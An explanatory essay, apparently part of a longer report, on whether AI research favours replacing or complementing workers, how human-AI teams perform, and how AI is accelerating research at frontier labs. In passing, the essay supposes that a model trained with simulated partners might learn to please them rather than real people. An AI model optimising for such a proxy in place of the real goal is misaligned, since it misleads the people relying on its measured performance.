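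AI companies may now have more influence over the agenda than donors. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff searched research for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Donors can fund such work elsewhere, which is a reason to want more donors, with a wider range of views. Canada and Germany have begun to act as donors by funding LawZero, but American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research.

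## Can researchers be drawn toward AI that complements workers?

Some economists want AI researchers to build more complementary AI, which raises the value of human work instead of replacing it. Researchers' ambitions may affect whether anyone builds such systems, while prices and taxes affect whether companies buy them.

### One job, two systems

Suppose a hospital employs ten radiologists, who spend half their time reading mammograms. One company offers a system that reads mammograms better than they can. If the number of patients stays the same, the hospital needs only five radiologists. Another company offers a system that detects early warning signs no person could see and shows the radiologist where they are. The hospital can then provide a new kind of care, which makes an hour of a radiologist's time worth more to it, so it might hire an eleventh.

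The first system replaces radiologists and the second complements them, but the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) admits in *The Turing Trap* that substitutes and complements can be hard to tell apart in practice. He points out that a radiologist has 26 tasks besides reading scans, such as comforting worried patients and planning care with other doctors. If automation made readings cheaper and led to many more scans, a hospital might need more radiologists for those other tasks. Jet engines similarly let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, but air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

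### Three reasons to replace people

"The Turing Trap," an essay by Brynjolfsson, takes its name from Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game," in which a machine succeeds if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. He argues that pursuing human-like AI can lead to a trap in which workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them, first over pay and then in politics, so they can't insist on a share of the wealth the machines create. He also thinks replacing workers creates less wealth in the long run. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine.

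The economist Daron Acemoglu also argues that innovation can take a direction that is worse for society. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) summarises his work with Pascual Restrepo, in which automation pushes workers out of existing tasks while other innovations create new tasks for them. If innovation leans too far towards automation, both wages and productivity growth can suffer.

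The market may be one reason AI is built to replace workers. Labour is the largest cost at almost every company, and replacing a worker with a machine is easier than redesigning a business around what people and machines can do together. Losing a job also harms the worker's family and town, but the employer has no reason to take that harm into account.

Tax policy is another. Brynjolfsson, citing work by Acemoglu and others, says the United States taxes labour much more heavily than equipment. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $52,000 (again, invented numbers). Without taxes, the company would keep the worker. If taxes add $5,000 to the worker's cost and nothing to the machine's, the company saves $3,000 by buying the machine, although society gains nothing.

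The remaining cause is researchers' vision of what AI is for. Brynjolfsson says many of the best minds in the field were drawn to "strong AI", which aimed to match human intelligence, rather than "weak AI", which aimed to build machines that help people. *Closer to Language than Steam* suggests governments could use tax breaks or research funding to encourage complementary AI, such as tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. But if researchers' vision is the main problem, tax breaks for employers may not solve it.

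Evidence that isolates this third cause is hard to find. Kulveit and colleagues note that economic models usually explain the direction of technology by prices or policy and seldom account for leaderboards and publication norms. Brynjolfsson's own account also mixes ambition with convenience. Professors struggle to think of student projects that are new, useful and achievable, and copying something people already do at least guarantees that it is possible. A professor who chooses projects this way may not care about human-like intelligence. A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to offer researchers grants for both kinds of AI and estimate how much extra money they would need to choose the complementary kind, as Myers did for biologists' topics.

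### What workers want and what researchers build

The available evidence is less direct. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Workers considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the whole task for them. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the 844 tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, so many workers saw automating one task as a way to complement the rest of their job.

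Workers also said how closely they would need to work with AI on each task. An equal partnership was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. On 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted a larger role than AI experts thought necessary.

The 52 experts also judged which tasks AI could already do. Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings into four zones.

| | AI could already do it | AI could not yet do it |
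|---|---|---|
| Workers wanted it automated | "Green Light" | "R&D Opportunity" |
| Workers didn't want it automated | "Red Light" | "Low Priority" |

They then used a language model to match the tasks with research papers on AI agents and with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known investor. About 41 percent of the start-up matches were in the two zones where workers didn't want automation. But the average number of start-ups per task didn't differ significantly between the zones, so founders seem to have ignored workers' wishes rather than opposed them.

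The research papers matched workers' wishes better, because they were more concentrated in the R&D Opportunity zone. Researchers look for problems that AI can't yet solve, but this doesn't explain why they would favour these tasks over the ones in the Low Priority zone, which were also beyond AI. The match could be a coincidence, because the papers were mostly about computing, and the three tasks with the most papers all belonged to computer scientists or programmers. Still, the comparison is little evidence that researchers are keener than businesspeople to replace workers. The experts' ratings are also badly out of date, because agents have become far more capable since early 2025.

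Benchmarks for AI agents are dominated by computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6 percent of US employment. For *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total, and used a language model to match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to a US government catalogue of occupations. Other fields barely appeared, even where most of the work happens on a computer. If researchers mainly wanted to replace human labour, we might expect them instead to test AI on the work that employs the most people or costs the most.

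| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers prefer tasks with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check. The market and the vision of human-like intelligence are competing explanations, but both would also give researchers reason to automate management, since managers are expensive and a human-like AI should be able to do their work. Convenience is probably not the whole explanation, because a lab that wants AI to speed up its own research has good reason to start with programming. But if it is the main cause, making complementary AI easy to test would achieve more than persuading researchers to care about workers.

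### Scoring a person and an AI together

*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes a test of this kind, called a "centaur evaluation", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The evaluator decides who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result, then compares how well the person does alone, the AI does alone, and the two do together.

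A model that wins on an ordinary benchmark can lose in a centaur evaluation, where it works with a person. In an invented example, two models each judge 100 cases, and a person working alone gets 75 percent right. Model A gets 85 right but never indicates doubt, so the person can't spot its 15 errors and accepts all its answers. Model B gets only 80 right, but it marks 20 cases as uncertain, including 15 of its 20 errors. The person decides those 20 cases and gets 15 right. Model B was right on 75 of the other 80, so together they get 90 right, compared with 85 for the person and Model A.

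Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that this can happen in practice, because people work badly with an accurate AI if they can't predict its mistakes. Solo scores can also overstate how useful a model is. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. Unlike human programmers, the AI agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability.

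Tests with people cost more, take longer and are harder to repeat than tests of AI alone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations as still in preparation. Other researchers have already produced some. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people, AI and teams of both on programming problems, and *CentaurBench* (2026) tests how well language models augment or automate real-world work.

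Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for early tests and real ones for systems close to release. They accept that simulated people don't show the full range of human bias, tiredness and emotion. This is a bigger problem for training than for testing. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of scored attempts, so a lab training a model to collaborate would probably have to rely on simulated partners. The model might then learn to work well with them rather than with real people.

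A team score also doesn't necessarily favour complementary AI. A model that is right 99 percent of the time would do very well in a centaur evaluation even if the person did nothing. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project therefore recommends reporting how much each extra minute of human time adds to the result. An employer could use that figure to see whether people are still useful, but it would make a poor target for researchers, who could raise it by building a model that leaves more of the work undone.

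### When the person makes the result worse

The case for human-AI teams assumes that people add something. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

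The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better on their own. When people were better, the team beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments used an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on two different tasks. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, and working with the AI raised that to 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the team 69 percent, which was still below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are less accurate than the AI are also bad at judging when to trust it.

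This is a serious problem for complementary AI, because as models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks. An employer who cares only about accuracy would have a reason to remove the person. But the experiments tested single tasks, and a radiologist who adds nothing to the reading of a mammogram may still be essential to the patient's care.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which people were shown the correct answer after each case. Teams tended to do better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, teams scored about 0.30 standard deviations above the better of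 the person or the AI alone, though this estimate is very uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below. None of the experiments compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

### A different goal for the field

Some researchers would rather change the field's goals than how it measures progress. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to artificial general intelligence as a goal partly because people don't agree on what the term means. They also think the goal lets researchers postpone decisions about what a system is for, which they call "generality debt". OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which comes close to making replacing workers the aim.

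They want the field to pursue many specific goals and to involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. If it must have one overall goal, they propose supporting and benefiting people. They grant that some definitions of AGI avoid some of the problems, but they think a better definition wouldn't be enough, because any single grand goal would still crowd out others and encourage hype.

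Their argument may be reaching the wrong people. Most respondents to the AAAI survey already prioritised something else over AGI, but the frontier labs pursued AGI anyway. A specific goal also won't necessarily help workers, since the goal could be to replace call-centre staff.

Defenders of general AI can reply that the same ability can automate work or complement workers, and that the buyer decides which. A model that can write a legal contract can also help a lawyer improve one. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic classed 52 percent of the tasks people do with Claude as augmenting human work in its latest figures, up from 47 percent in 2025. Wang and colleagues add that an agent may automate a small task, such as writing a sorting program, while augmenting the larger job of preparing a lecture on algorithms.

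Researchers still make choices that affect how useful a model is as a partner. They can train it to ask questions when instructions are unclear, admit uncertainty or help its user learn. But Kulveit and colleagues complain that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers.

The start-up Humans& is an attempt to attract researchers with this goal. *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the founders came from Anthropic, xAI and Google and want to strengthen people's contribution at work rather than replace it. The company was three months old when it raised the $480 million. Felicis, a venture firm that invested, says Humans& will use reinforcement learning to reward long-term results instead of immediate "right" answers, so that its models become reliable long-term partners.

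Humans& shows that at least some researchers will leave leading labs for this goal, and that investors will fund them to pursue it. But *Announcing our investment in humans&* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from another investor, gives both the founders' research credentials and their different vision as reasons for backing them, so it's hard to know how much the goal itself mattered. The $480 million investment would cover only about ten days of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026. And if Humans& makes each worker much more productive, some of its customers may decide they need fewer workers.

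## Will researchers keep their influence as AI does more of the research?

AI companies are also automating the work of their own researchers. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worried mainly about where this could lead, but it may also weaken their bargaining power, which depends on how few people can do their jobs. At first, automation can strengthen that power, because a researcher gets more done when AI writes the code and runs the experiments, so the lab loses more when that person leaves. Later, a lab may need fewer researchers but depend heavily on those who choose the problems and judge the results.

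### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

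METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. This score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

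The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic has accelerated less than it seems.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, so the assessment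 doesn't show whether safety research is speeding up too.

Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than double the labour. Cotra reasons that if compute grows as before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed, so researchers must improve algorithms two to three times as fast. They also need compute to test their ideas. In the substitution formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of the product of compute and labour. With compute fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic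 could have matched it by hiring, however many people it added.

If this is right, METR's result counts against one of the two conflicting estimates of how easily labour can replace compute at frontier labs, unless AI also helped researchers learn more from each experiment. That estimate is an elasticity of zero, which implies that extra AI labour would have achieved nothing without more compute for experiments.

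### What the agents can do

METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete about half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so METR has people do many of the tasks first. In METR's original chart, the time horizon of leading models doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added far longer tasks, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

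These estimates are noisy for long tasks. In March, METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, and to choosing a research direction, because nobody can quickly check the answer.

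OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. In November the company said that agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

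By May, Claude was responsible for more than 80 percent of the code that staff added to Anthropic's codebase, according to BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?*. But shares of code and days of agent effort measure how much work AI does, not whether the ideas behind it are good.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He extrapolated METR's results to the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents could manage in real work, and 41 times as long as those Google's could. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so a lab may need its researchers for longer than METR's chart suggests.

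### What a walkout would cost

How much automation weakens researchers depends on whether agents can keep working without them. Suppose agents do three days of work for every day a researcher works, close to OpenAI's ratio in August, and that an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, which is probably too generous to the agents. Now suppose 80 percent of the researchers leave. The table again uses equal weights and an elasticity of 1, with a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

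| How the lab does research | Output before | Output after the walkout | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 1 | 0.45 | 45% |
| Agents that need a researcher's direction | 2 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Agents that can work alone | 2 | 1.79 | 89% |

If the agents need direction, the lab loses twice as much research from the walkout as it would have without AI. If they can work alone, the lab loses only about a tenth of its output. It could then double the number of agents and raise its output to about 2.5, which is more than before anyone left.

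The labs' most important work still seems closer to the case where agents need direction. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Routine work is probably closer to the case where they don't, so a walkout by people who mainly write or test code might already set a lab back less than it would have two years ago.

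Control of compute also matters more, because compute can now run agents that do research work as well as experiments. If researchers walked out, managers could move chips from serving customers to running agents. Researchers may also depend more on their employer, even if they become far more productive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days. Researchers who leave can't take that compute with them, though a rival lab may offer as much. Managers can also withdraw it from those who stay, just as OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

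### Who picks the problems when agents do the research?

In current experiments, people usually still choose the main question. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested a system called Station, in which six agents running on models from three companies propose research, run experiments and read one another's papers. Du and Chung took the main questions from three papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for talks, and divided each paper's findings into about ten parts. They then gave the agents each question and the equipment to study it, but withheld the findings and blocked web access.

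Station's agents rediscovered 62.7 percent of these parts on average. A system in which one OpenAI agent delegated work to others rediscovered 15.4 percent, and versions of another system, AI Scientist-v2, rediscovered 14.4 to 20.6 percent. Station did best on a question from a 2025 paper that the models might have seen in training. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other systems used some of the same models and rediscovered far less.

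Du and Chung added two features to keep the agents from drifting towards easy questions, a tendency known as the streetlight effect. A supervising agent held the others to their research proposals for a minimum period. The system also regularly made them stop and reconsider their work, often from the viewpoint of a human researcher in the field. On one task, removing both features cut the share of findings the agents recovered from 75.8 to 57.9 percent. Even with both features, the agents put considerable effort into directions that human researchers would find uninteresting or unpromising.

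Human preferences thus entered the experiment through the question, the instructions and the score. The score counted only findings that the original researchers had made, so no other discovery, however surprising, would have raised it. The study can't show whether agents left to themselves would choose better or worse problems than human researchers do.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, looked more directly at models' preferences. They gave eight language models the goal and results of a machine-learning project and asked them to choose its next step from two options. The project's authors had recommended one option, and the other came from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 pairs, drawn from 19 papers, and saw each pair twice, once in each order.

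The models chose the authors' suggestion both times in 45 to 67.5 percent of pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. They chose the alternative both times in 15 to 36.2 percent. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently rejected the authors' suggestion. If each model had done so independently at the average rate, this would have happened in about 11 pairs. The models may therefore share some preferences, although some of the alternatives may have been better ideas. The models repeatedly chose work on larger scale or broader generalization over a new method or application, but Trehan and Chopra did not adjust for how often each kind of option was available.

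In a pilot, ten people answered some of the same questions and chose the authors' suggestion 61 percent of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so their results aren't directly comparable with the models'. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5, are several generations old. The suggestions at the end of a paper are also a weak guide to human taste, because authors often list work they don't intend to do.

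Agents may also follow one another. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent was a fresh run of the same OpenAI model and could choose any number of papers to read in full. Half of the agents, split into five communities, saw how many earlier agents had picked each paper. The other half, also split into five communities, had no information about others' choices.

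| | Choosing independently | Seeing earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen by at least one agent | 90 | 73 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |

The rise in concentration was the same size after Chupilkin adjusted for the smaller number of choices. Most favourites stayed the same, so popularity mainly strengthened the agents' existing tastes. But it could also create new favourites. In a second experiment with 200 agents, Chupilkin gave randomly selected papers five invented earlier readers. Agents then chose those papers 60 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for papers without the invented readers.

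This looks like the Matthew effect among machines, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is among people. Chupilkin tested only AI agents, all using the same model, whereas people in a field have different training and may choose an unpopular topic because it has less competition. The agents also didn't have to spend time reading what they chose or years working on it. The lack of variety is realistic, though, for a lab that runs thousands of copies of one model. Whoever trains that model, or decides what its copies see about one another's work, could influence more research than any professor does.

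### Two forecasts

Some forecasters expect researchers' influence to fade soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They moved this date earlier after reading METR's assessment, and their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A lab that reached this point would have little reason to fear a walkout, so researchers' influence would fall and never return to its current level.

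Alternatively, influence could pass to a smaller group whose members each have more power. Suppose 50 people in a hypothetical lab of 1,000 choose the research directions, and agents take over most of the other 950 jobs. The 50 would no longer need to persuade colleagues to join a project, and a sceptical engineer could no longer slow one down by declining to help. Some of the 50 might be executives, so researchers as a profession could lose influence even if a few gained a great deal.

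The evidence from late 2026 fits the second forecast better, because people still set priorities at the labs and models are weakest at the judgment needed to set them. But both could come true in turn, with power concentrating in a few people until AI can do their work too.

A fall in hiring wouldn't show which forecast is right, because both predict that labs will need fewer junior researchers. Rising pay for a few stars would also be ambiguous, since a lab may pay them mainly to keep its secrets from rivals. A better test would compare teams that lose the people who set their research directions, but keep the same agents and compute, with similar teams whose leaders stay. If the teams that lost their leaders fall well behind, influence has concentrated in such leaders. If the gap shrinks with each new generation of models, that influence is fading. The labs have the data for this comparison,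 and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest that an outside evaluator could make it, though the company might redact the result.
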